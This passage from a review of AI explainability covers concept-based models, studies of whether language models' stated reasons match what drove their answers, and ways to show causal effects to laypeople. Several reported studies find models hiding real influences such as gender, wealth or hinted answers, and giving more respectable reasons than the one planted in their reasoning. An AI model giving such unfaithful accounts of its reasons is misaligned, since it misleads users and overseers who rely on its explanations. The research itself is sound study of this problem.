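| Aircraft control | CCW-Net | 94.5% | 50% |
| Aircraft control | CCW-Net without the causal criteria | 88.1% | 50% |
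| Aircraft control | CW-Net | 50.0% | 50% |
| Racing game | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 33% |
| Racing game | CCW-Net without the causal criteria | 87.5% | 33% |
| Racing game | CW-Net | 33.1% | 33% |
| Bird photos | CCW-Net without the causal criteria | 91.3% | about 6% |
| Bird photos | Concept bottleneck model | 41.6% | about 6% |

CW-Net did no better than an even spread in either control task, although it identified the aircraft concepts with 91.2% accuracy for lead and lag and 98.2% for climb and dive. When the aircraft was climbing in lead pursuit, the absent concept "lag pursuit" accounted for 41.0% of the effect, more than "lead pursuit" at 30.5% or "climb" at 10.6%. A display listing the two present concepts would have described the flight correctly but misled people about which concepts most affected the controls.

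Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture. It reached 88.1% on the aircraft task without the causal criteria and about 6 points more with them, a difference close to the margin of error. Adding the criteria to CW-Net's architecture raised its share only from 50.0% to 51.7%.

The criteria mattered much more when Rountree and colleagues added a placebo, an extra concept that should play no part in the decision. The share of the effect that went through the placebo was 98.2% without the criteria and 28.2% with them. Concept accuracy and flying performance were almost the same in both cases, so a developer could not have detected the problem from either measure. Even the lower share means that adding concepts in case they prove useful is risky.

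Wrong labels also did damage that the usual checks didn't show. In a wider version of CCW-Net, making 10% of the aircraft labels wrong cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on lead and lag barely moved, from 96.4% to 96.2%. One likely reason is that noisy labels teach the model to give absent concepts a small score instead of zero, and those small scores can carry other information. Missing labels did less harm. With concept labels on only 10% of the data, the share was still 93.3%.

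Greater faithfulness can make a model worse at imitating the original. In the racing game, the version of CCW-Net in the table imitated the original driver with an average squared error of 0.042, against 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both completed the track. A version of CCW-Net with 16 numbers per concept reduced the error to 0.0025, but its share from present concepts was only 75.3%.

In the bird comparison, Rountree and colleagues weighted concept errors at 1 for CCW-Net and 0.01 for the bottleneck model, so some of the gap between the models may come from that difference. They present the result as a comparison of architectures because neither model used the causal criteria. About 80% of the test photos had also been used to train the underlying network, so CCW-Net's 99.6% concept accuracy is probably too high for new photos.

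For these tests, Rountree and colleagues trained CW-Net's architecture on a flight simulator with four concepts and a racing game with three, rather than using the planner that drove on real roads. The results refute the general argument that if a model computes its decision from concepts, the concepts it displays must cause that decision. It is still unknown how misleading the car's own display was.

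### When an absent concept is the reason

The absence of a concept can be a good reason for a prediction. A bird without a red crest is probably not a cardinal, and Maria got no invitation because she lacks long experience. Rountree and colleagues assume that absent concepts should have no effect in a faithful model, which seems to rule out both explanations.

The objection weakens their measurements less than one might expect. In the aircraft test, both matched cases lack the absent concept, so its absence can't explain a change in the controls. In the bird test, they set each concept to "absent" in turn and measure how much the output changes. If the photo shows no red crest, this removes only a leftover score, such as 0.04, and leaves the evidence against a cardinal in place. The hiring rule would score perfectly on this test, even though it rejected Maria for her missing experience. Setting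 that experience to zero changes nothing, while removing her degree lowers her score by 0.1, so the degree, the one concept she has, accounts for 100% of the effect.

The 58.4% that absent concepts contributed in the bottleneck model therefore came from leftover scores. Some of these scores may be reasonable, since 0.3 is a fair way to express doubt about a blurred crest. A photo had about 7 present concepts and 105 absent ones on average, so a typical present concept had roughly ten times the effect of a typical absent one. But a list of only the present concepts would not show that the absent ones had the larger combined effect.

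The objection is much stronger against the necessity criterion used in training. Giving Maria long experience would raise her score from 0.3 to 0.8, so the hiring rule fails the criterion by 0.5, even though the rule is completely transparent and this change is exactly what she needs to know about. In the aircraft example, the criterion can even contradict itself. It requires the controls to stay set to climb when "dive" is added during a climb, and to stay set to dive when "climb" is added during a dive. Both changes leave "climb" and "dive" switched on, so the model would have to give two different answers to the same concepts, unless their vectors also carried other information about the situation.

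Rountree and colleagues give the criterion a low weight, so it only pushes the model in this direction, and it did not contribute to the bird result. But if a model fully met the criterion, its prediction would not change when a user changed a concept from absent to present. If a radiologist noticed a bone spur that the model had missed and ticked the box for it, the grade would stay the same.

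## Reasons that language models give for their own answers

When someone asks a chatbot which applicants to interview, it usually gives reasons along with the names. The model writes these reasons in everyday words, so nobody has to choose concepts or build a bottleneck model. The reason "Maria lacks long experience" is a causal claim that her experience affected the answer. Leaving out her age and postcode implies that they didn't. We can test both claims by changing those facts and asking again.

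A fluent explanation is not evidence of what caused a language model's answer. Models learn from human writing, which is full of justifications for hiring decisions, so a model can produce a normal-sounding justification whatever caused its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. The paper also warns that asking for an explanation can make answers less accurate, so the request may change the decision being explained.

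### A nursing job and a missing reason

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. One was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of trials and age in 62%, but never gender.

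The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. If gender had played no part, Candidate B, now a man, would still have won about 74% of the time. Instead, he won 30% of the time, and the 54-year-old, now a woman, won 70%. The explanations still never mentioned gender. One was that her age gave her more life and work experience, which was just as true when the 54-year-old was a man. Someone who read only that explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

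### Comparing effects with mentions

To find such gaps in other questions, Matton and colleagues compare how much each concept affects the answers with how often the explanations cite it. A second language model, GPT-4o, does the editing and the reading:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, with their current values and plausible alternatives, and puts each concept in a broad category such as "identity" or "behaviour".
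2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else kept.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. A statistical model estimates how far each change shifted the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as reasons.

The causal effect of a concept C in a question x is

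CE(x, C) = average of D(P′ ‖ P) over the alternative values of C

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) ÷ P(y)], summed over the possible answers y

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Swapping the nurses' genders gives

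D = 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason:

EE(x, C) = average of that share over all values of C, including the original one

For gender, this is (0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0. The faithfulness of the explanations for one question is then

F(x) = correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in x

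and the score for a whole set of questions is the average of F(x). A score of 1 means that mentions rise in step with effects. A negative score means that the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of an effect, and a question may contain just three concepts, too few for a reliable correlation. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which analyses all the questions together so that the estimates for each question also draw on data from the others. The model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. For example, if gender affects the answers to several hiring questions, it probably affects the answers to the next one. They estimate the correlations in a similar way, which moves each question's score towards the overall score.

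### What the explanations left out

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the faithfulness scores with 90% credible intervals. Each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true score if the statistical model is right.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
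| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that this may be chance.

One of the social bias questions describes two men helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Its effects and mentions were:

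| Concept | Causal effect (CE) | Share of explanations citing it (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation between the two columns is −0.50, and the hierarchical model's estimate is −0.34. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often named the man who asked for help. They suspect that safety training makes the model decline to judge people when a question mentions their social identity, in which case the explanation left out a safeguard rather than a prejudice.

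GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question. Yet it was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was rich as when he was poor, and it never gave wealth as a reason. A model can therefore score fairly high while omitting the kind of reason that users would most want to know about.

In one medical question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses hospital meals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of long-term treatment depended most on her mental state on arrival, with an effect of 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned this. Nearly all cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

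### Concepts that don't change separately

The method assumes that each concept can change while the others stay the same. This holds for the nurses' genders, but not for age and long experience on a CV, because no 22-year-old has worked for twenty years. Removing a concept can also fail if the rest of the text reveals it. A CV without a date of birth may still list a graduation year, and the estimated effect of age will then be too small. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with correlated concepts, and suggest changing several at once.

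Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that changing one concept at a time can't reveal how concepts interact. When they applied the method to descriptions of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent cases.

Both measures also ignore the direction of a factor's effect. An explanation that cites a candidate's age as a point in her favour gets full credit for citing age, even if her age counted against her.

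### Omitted and idle reasons in later models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned reasons in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the concept and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers flagged a concept if it had a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions.

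In hiring, the flagged effects favoured women and Black applicants by about 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model and on how the application signalled gender or race. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions. In its reasoning about two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

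Effects this small are hard to see in local explanations. If gender changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it may be true for most applicants, and none of them will learn that the model treats men and women differently.

Models also cite reasons that have no effect on their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested this on clinical questions by removing the concepts that models had cited. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the cited anatomical findings had driven the answer. These figures may be too low, because removing one symptom doesn't change the answer if another is enough for the diagnosis.

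### Reasoning before the answer or a justification after it

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might seem more trustworthy than a justification written afterwards, because it can affect the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, confirmed that the reasoning does affect the answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where the models almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted an instruction to leave him out into the models' reasoning, and asked the models why he was missing.

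When the inserted reason was plausible, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name, Qwen3-235B left the expected item out of about 93% of its lists and gave the inserted reason 71% of the time. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, it left the item out almost as often but gave that reason only 18% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gave the plausible reason 14% of the time and hatred of humans 1% of the time. The models instead gave more respectable reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

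A model's reasoning text can also omit what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, both mentioned it in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the visible answer did in 0.5%. The 55.4% may be too high because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in long reasoning without being the reason for the answer.

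Researchers have also compared how well the two kinds of text help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation written for the user helped more than the reasoning did, possibly because the reasoning was more than five times as long. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found almost no difference between step-by-step reasoning and a justification written after the answer. These results don't contradict Young's, because reasoning mentions more of what influenced an answer but probably also more of what didn't, and the observer has to tell the two apart.

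### Predicting the next answer

Researchers call this kind of test *counterfactual simulatability*. If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, it should help an observer predict what the model will do when the facts change. Mayne and colleagues showed observers a question, the model's answer and a second question that differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. The observers predicted the model's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

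NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain, meaning the share of errors eliminated, was therefore 0.0955 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 35%. Across 18 models, the newest from late 2025, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Across subjects, it ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

All five observers were language models. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the explanation, all five made the wrong prediction after reading it. In one case, which resembles the nursing example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. The reason it gave was a preference for not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

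Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other models it fell by less. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasons. But almost nine-tenths of the gain remained with explanations from models that had no access to those reasons, so most of the benefit may come from learning what a sensible answer would depend on.

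People gained much less from the explanations. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, before and after they read its explanation of a related answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though seeing the question a second time may have contributed. In one case, a participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

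On a larger set of questions, the same explanations and those of two other models improved the accuracy of language-model observers by 15 to 32 percentage points on average. But on the questions that people had also answered, the language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of what a human reader would learn.

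### Training models to give better reasons

Developers can also use simulatability as a training goal, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) does. Its example is a model that describes itself as refusing every request containing the word "bomb", and no others. That is a bad rule, but if the description is accurate, users can predict which requests the model will refuse.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. They planted cues such as a professor's opinion. After training, an observer scored 35 points higher at detecting whether a cue had changed the answer. On more general questions, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one.

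In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report, might change the model's view of Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit. In two small models, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Training on one type of insertion helped little or not at all with the other. Models trained only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer learned to do so, but still left influential insertions out of their explanations.

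*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied errors and oddities from ordinary use instead of planted cues. For instance, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of questions. But a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour as well as that model did itself, which suggests that the model had no special access to its own workings.

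Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can query the model can make the edit and check the result. A recruiter would have to do this several times, since GPT-3.5 gave different answers to identical questions in the nursing example. Maria can't do it if only the employer has access to the model.

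## Showing causes in words, charts and altered examples

An estimate of a concept's effect is a number, and it has to be presented in a form an applicant can understand. Jin and colleagues identified twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge, including feature charts, altered examples and rules, and tested them as cards with 32 laypeople. Each form expresses a slightly different causal claim and can lead readers to different mistakes.

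Maria has a degree but not long experience. She scored 0.3, so she was not invited. Her result is a good test case because we know the hiring rule exactly, and any mistake must therefore come from the presentation.

### A sentence

The employer could write to Maria, "If you had had long work experience, our software would have scored you 0.8 instead of 0.3, and we would have invited you." This means that changing only the work experience on her CV would have changed the software's output. Maria may also take it as a statement about the world and conclude that a long career makes people better at the job, or that other employers would have rejected her too.

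In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found this kind of mistake in two experiments. In the first, 93 people had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if any one of nine factors had been different, for example if Tom had a master's degree or owned an office plant. Everyone then rated how strongly they would recommend changing each factor to raise his salary.

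People who read the explanations gave higher ratings than the other two groups. They did not see the factors as more predictive of salary than people shown only the prediction did, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for education or choice of sector, which people tended to recommend anyway.

In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a note about correlation and causation. For those who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. The note lowered their ratings to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It appeared on its own page and again before the questions, so small print at the bottom of a letter would probably have less effect.

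Maria needs a different note because the software's score decides whether she gets an invitation, whereas an AI system's prediction has no influence on Tom's salary. Telling her that the explanation is only about correlations would be wrong, since her missing experience did cause the rejection. The employer could write instead: "This explains how our software scored your CV. It does not mean that people with longer careers do the job better, or that other employers use the same rule." Such a note corrects the same kind of mistake without denying the real cause, though Tešić and Hahn did not test it.

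### A bar chart

A bar chart can show the effects of both concepts at once. In this version, the new score and the decision stand next to each bar:

| Change to Maria's CV | Change in score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add long experience | +0.5 ██████████ | 0.8 | Invited |
| Remove the degree | −0.1 ██ | 0.2 | Not invited |

Each bar is a claim about how far the score would move if only that concept changed. Without the last column, Maria could easily take the second bar to mean that her degree improved her chances of an invitation, when it improved only her score.

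A chart of these effects also looks much like a chart of the observed invitation rates, which are 80% for applicants with a degree and 30% for the rest. Readers tend to see causes in charts of observed rates too. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which people mistook correlation for causation with every type of chart tested, though bars gave a weaker impression of causality than lines or dots. In their own paper, *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), Xiong and colleagues considered it too early for firm design rules and suggested testing written notes on charts.

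Readers' existing beliefs about what causes what also affect how they interpret charts. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) found this by asking people about 56 pairs of concepts, first without charts and then with them. Someone who is sure that degrees get people hired may therefore see the 80% and the 30% as proof. A title such as "How Maria's score would change if we changed only this item" at least makes clear which kind of chart it is.

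Another common mistake is to add the bars together, even though total effects can overlap and one concept can substitute for another. For the employer who accepts a degree *or* long experience, the chart of an applicant with both would have two bars of length zero, yet she would not be invited if she had neither.

Many charts avoid this problem by using Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, so that the bars always add up to that difference. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If the baseline is an applicant with neither qualification, then for the applicant with both, whichever qualification is added first brings the invitation and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of 0.5. She would still get the invitation without her degree, so a reader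 would be wrong to conclude that losing it would halve her chances. A chart like this should be labelled as dividing up the credit for a result, and should show separately what would happen without each item.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people without technical training understand a model from Shapley values. Participants saw loan requests in a spreadsheet, with red shading on facts that raised the predicted risk of default and blue shading on facts that lowered it. When the shading appeared, the 107 online participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7. They then described how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions, getting 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, they lowered their average rating to 3.64. Forty people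 who did the study with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers.

Chromik and colleagues had expected people to overestimate their understanding, partly because Shapley values hide interactions. A fact may matter a lot for some borrowers and hardly at all for others, but each cell shows only one number, for one borrower. The experiment did not compare Shapley values with another kind of chart, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from hidden interactions.

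### An original beside its altered copy

The employer could also show Maria two CVs side by side, her own with a score of 0.3 and a copy with ten years of experience and a score of 0.8. By showing the pair, the employer claims that the edit caused the difference. But if Maria graduated two years ago, the copy will look impossible unless the graduation date changes too, and then she can't tell which edit mattered. The employer should highlight every edit and, if the date changed, confirm that changing it alone has no effect. If the edit were a degree instead, printing the decision under each score would again prevent a misunderstanding, because both CVs would be marked "not invited".

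Altered examples work well for images because people can see a change at a glance. *Explaining in Style* (Lang and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which trains an image generator to reproduce the details that a classifier responds to. It then searches the generator's internal settings for those that most affect the classifier's output. StylEx shows a photo beside a copy with one property changed, and prints the classifier's probability on each. For a classifier that judges how old people look, the most influential property was glasses.

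Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the properties. Participants watched two animations of the same property changing, then chose which of two others showed that property. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication with 54 participants and lower-quality images, also found the properties recognisable, though only "to a certain degree". Participants in the original test did not have to say how the classifier would respond to a property, so they could score perfectly without understanding its effect.

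Lang and colleagues warn that a change in the classifier's output does not imply a change in the true label. Few people would conclude from the age example that glasses make anyone older, but StylEx also explains classifiers of diseased leaves and retinal scans, where a layperson may not know enough to notice this kind of mistake. Changing how a diseased leaf looks in an image doesn't cure the plant, so the caption on the altered image should be "the software would label this leaf healthy", not "healthy leaf".

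The leaf classifier also shows why viewing changes one at a time can mislead. In one example, three changes to a diseased leaf each had a small effect on the probability of "healthy", but together they changed the label. Someone who saw only the three separate pairs, and not a picture with all three changes, would think that none of these properties could affect the outcome.

### A rule

A rule such as "if X and Y but not Z" means that every case with this combination gets the same result. Maria's rejection could be explained as "Not invited, because a degree is present and long experience is absent." This is true of every applicant like her, but she may think the degree counted against her, perhaps by making her overqualified. A good rule leaves out any condition that makes no difference to the result, as in the minimal sets that Canizales and colleagues look for. Maria's explanation would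 then be "Not invited, because long experience is absent."

Readers can also mistake one way of getting a result for the only way. If an employer invites applicants who have either a degree or long experience, someone who reads "Invited, because a degree is present" may conclude that everyone needs a degree. The explanation "A degree or long experience is enough" avoids this by stating both options.

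Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) used this form in *CoProNN* to explain a classifier of wild bees. Each explanation names a species and attributes the choice to the presence of certain concepts, such as "fuzzy orange", and the absence of others. To decide which concepts are present, they use an image generator to create examples of each one. They run these and some random images through the classifier, and find the ten whose activations are closest to those of the bee photo. In their experiment with people, a concept counted as present if at least four of these ten images were examples of it.

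Chiaburu and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used the explanations. Of these, 62% said they could grasp causal relationships from the explanations, while about a quarter found this difficult. But the method only measures similarity. It never changes "fuzzy orange" to see whether the species label changes, so it has not tested the causal link implied by the word "because". Participants may have learned how to tell the bees apart without learning what the classifier relied on.

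The explanations had little visible effect on performance. Each participant identified ten bees using the classifier's suggestions, two of which were wrong. Those who also saw explanations got 8.24 right on average, and those who saw only the suggestions got 8.05. People with explanations accepted 16 of 68 wrong suggestions, and people without them accepted 24 of 82. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot mistakes, but with so few participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

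### Text written by a language model

Designers can also put a written explanation next to a chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations for seven published graphics, including a heatmap of a circuit board and a chart of a patient's risk of death. In August 2026, 128 people saw each graphic once with its explanation and once without. They rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the model's prediction on five-point scales.

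The text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings for understanding rose for all seven graphics, and most for the circuit board, which had been among the hardest to understand. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. But 59% of participants said they used such tools at least once a week, so the sample was not very typical of people without training in machine learning.

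Neither rating measures whether people understood the graphics correctly. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have given people an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension tests for future work. Four of the seven graphics explained only one prediction, so someone who agreed more strongly that they knew how "the model" worked after reading about one circuit board may have been generalising too far. More trust isn't always an improvement, because a good explanation of a wrong prediction should reduce trust.

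The texts gave people other reasons to trust the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had been told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy and to end by saying how the graphic helps users, so the text about the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to think heatmaps are useful, but it doesn't help anyone understand the particular heatmap in front of them. A fairer test would give both groups the same background facts and show the interpretation to only one.

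Adding text creates another opportunity for error. The graphic may misrepresent the model, and the language model writing the text may then misread the graphic. If a chart shows that applicants with degrees get more invitations, the text can easily turn this correlation into a causal claim such as "a degree helps you get invited". It would be safer to give the language model the estimated effects and the changes that produced them, and have it explain only those effects.

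### How much to include

Whatever form an explanation takes, someone has to decide how many concepts to show. Chiaburu and colleagues describe showing either a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts or all those above a threshold. If the employer always shows the two largest effects, Maria will read about her degree even though it made no difference to the decision. If the employer shows only concepts that could change the decision on their own, she will read only about experience, which is what she needs. But the same rule would leave the explanation of the diseased leaf empty, because no single concept could change that prediction.

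A complete list of concepts can be too long to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example explanation of the label "bedroom" that combines 37 concepts, more than their recommended maximum of 32. But a short list can leave out most of what matters. For a classifier of cats and dogs, Lang and colleagues could change the label of only 25% of images by altering up to ten of the most influential properties, and they needed 40 to change the label of 94%. A chart for this classifier could show the largest effects and add a line for the combined effect of changing the remaining concepts.

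Concepts can also be too broad or too narrow. In crowdsourced experiments, people estimated a model's predictions better when explanations used moderately specific concepts. "Work history" would be too broad for Maria, because it could mean the length of her career, her job titles or a gap between jobs. A list of every job and date would be too detailed for her to see which fact mattered. Even "more experience" would be misleading if the software only checks whether she has worked for at least ten years, since a third year would then add nothing to her score. "At least ten years of work experience" is short and tells her what would change the result.

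Absent concepts need stricter selection, because a CV or a photo lacks countless things. A useful rule is to mention an absent concept only if adding it would change the output. This would include Maria's missing experience and exclude her missing pilot's licence. The word "absent" can also be wrong, and "not detected" would be more accurate. The bee *Andrena bicolor* is both fuzzy orange and shiny brown, but Chiaburu and colleagues' method usually gave a high score to only one of the two, so its explanation could describe a colour as absent when the user can see it in the photo.

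Uncertainty matters most when it could change the decision. The effects in the hiring rule are exact, but for a real model they are estimates, perhaps based on CVs rewritten by a language model. Maria needs a little more than 0.2 extra points to get an invitation. If long experience is estimated to add between 0.4 and 0.6 points, the employer can say that it would have got her an invitation. If the estimate is between 0.1 and 0.3, the employer should say only that it might have, and a chart should show the whole range with a line at the score needed for an invitation.

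A range needs a label explaining what it represents. Truss and colleagues point out that the error bars in one of their charts show one standard error, which is narrower than the usual 95% interval. One of these bars lies entirely above zero even though the effect is not statistically significant. A reader without statistical training would have no reason to suspect this, so wording such as "probably between 0.1 and 0.3" may be clearer than an error bar.

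### Why this and not that

The choice of concepts also depends on the foil, the alternative the reader has in mind. *Andrena bicolor* is fuzzy orange and shiny brown, *Andrena fulva* is only fuzzy orange, and *Andrena flavipes* is only shiny brown. A reader who asks why the software chose *bicolor* and not *fulva* needs to hear about the brown, while one who asks why it did not choose *flavipes* needs to hear about the orange. This assumes that the classifier relies on these colours, which would have to be tested by changing them. Listing both colours would be correct in each case, but readers would have to work out which one answers their question.

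The obvious comparison for Maria is with an applicant who was invited, and every example above uses that comparison. If she compares herself with her brother instead, she needs to know about the degree, which the best explanation of her rejection leaves out. A heading such as "Why you were not invited, compared with applicants who were" would make the comparison explicit. The employer can't print an answer to every question an applicant might have, which is one reason to offer controls, such as sliders, that let people change a concept themselves.

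## Causal diagrams and controls that let users change a concept

A causal diagram shows each concept as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Maria can use it to see whether a degree leads to long experience or whether both come with age, which a list with one number for her degree and one for long experience doesn't show. If the nodes also have controls, she can change a concept and see what happens to her score.

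### What a reader has to know about arrows

The hiring rule and the applicant data fit at least two diagrams:

- Degrees lead to long careers: degree → long experience → score, and degree → score
- Age explains both: age → degree → score, and age → long experience → score

A bar chart of direct effects looks the same in both cases. Only the first diagram has an indirect route from the degree to the score, from which a school-leaver can see that a degree may raise the score by more than its bar shows.

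An arrow means that changing the first concept can change the second even if every other concept in the diagram stays the same. A plain arrow doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative, how large it is or why it exists. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means there is no direct influence. The two concepts can still be related through others. If sex affects career breaks and career breaks affect the score, women may score lower even though no arrow runs from sex to the score. Readers can easily misread a missing arrow as a sign that the two concepts are unrelated, or that nobody has checked for an influence.

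Readers also need to know which arrows describe the model and which describe the world. The arrows pointing to the score describe the model, while the one from "degree" to "long experience" describes the world. Only the arrows to the score can be checked by running the software. Drawing the two kinds in different colours would make the difference easier to see.

### An interactive diagram compared with SHAP charts

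In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) used a causal diagram as the predictive model. An expert builds the diagram with help from a causal discovery algorithm, and the software predicts the outcome from equations attached to the arrows. In their housing example, industrialisation influences property tax, which influences house prices. When a user sets the tax to 300, the software blurs the arrows leading to the tax, because industrialisation can no longer affect the price through it.

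Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise tried two versions that ran on the same causal model. One had only the diagram, and the other had input boxes and two charts from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. In a typical task, participants had to lower a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000 with the fewest and smallest changes possible.

With SHAP, participants made an average of 5.68 changes to variables that had no effect on the prediction at the time. With the diagram, they made 3.00, or 47% fewer. The SHAP charts showed zero importance for these variables, but participants suspected that the variables might matter later or act through others. This was reasonable, since a zero-length bar doesn't show whether a variable is irrelevant or only blocked for now. However, the measure suited the diagram, which blurred the blocked routes. A SHAP chart that greyed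 out the same variables might have done as well.

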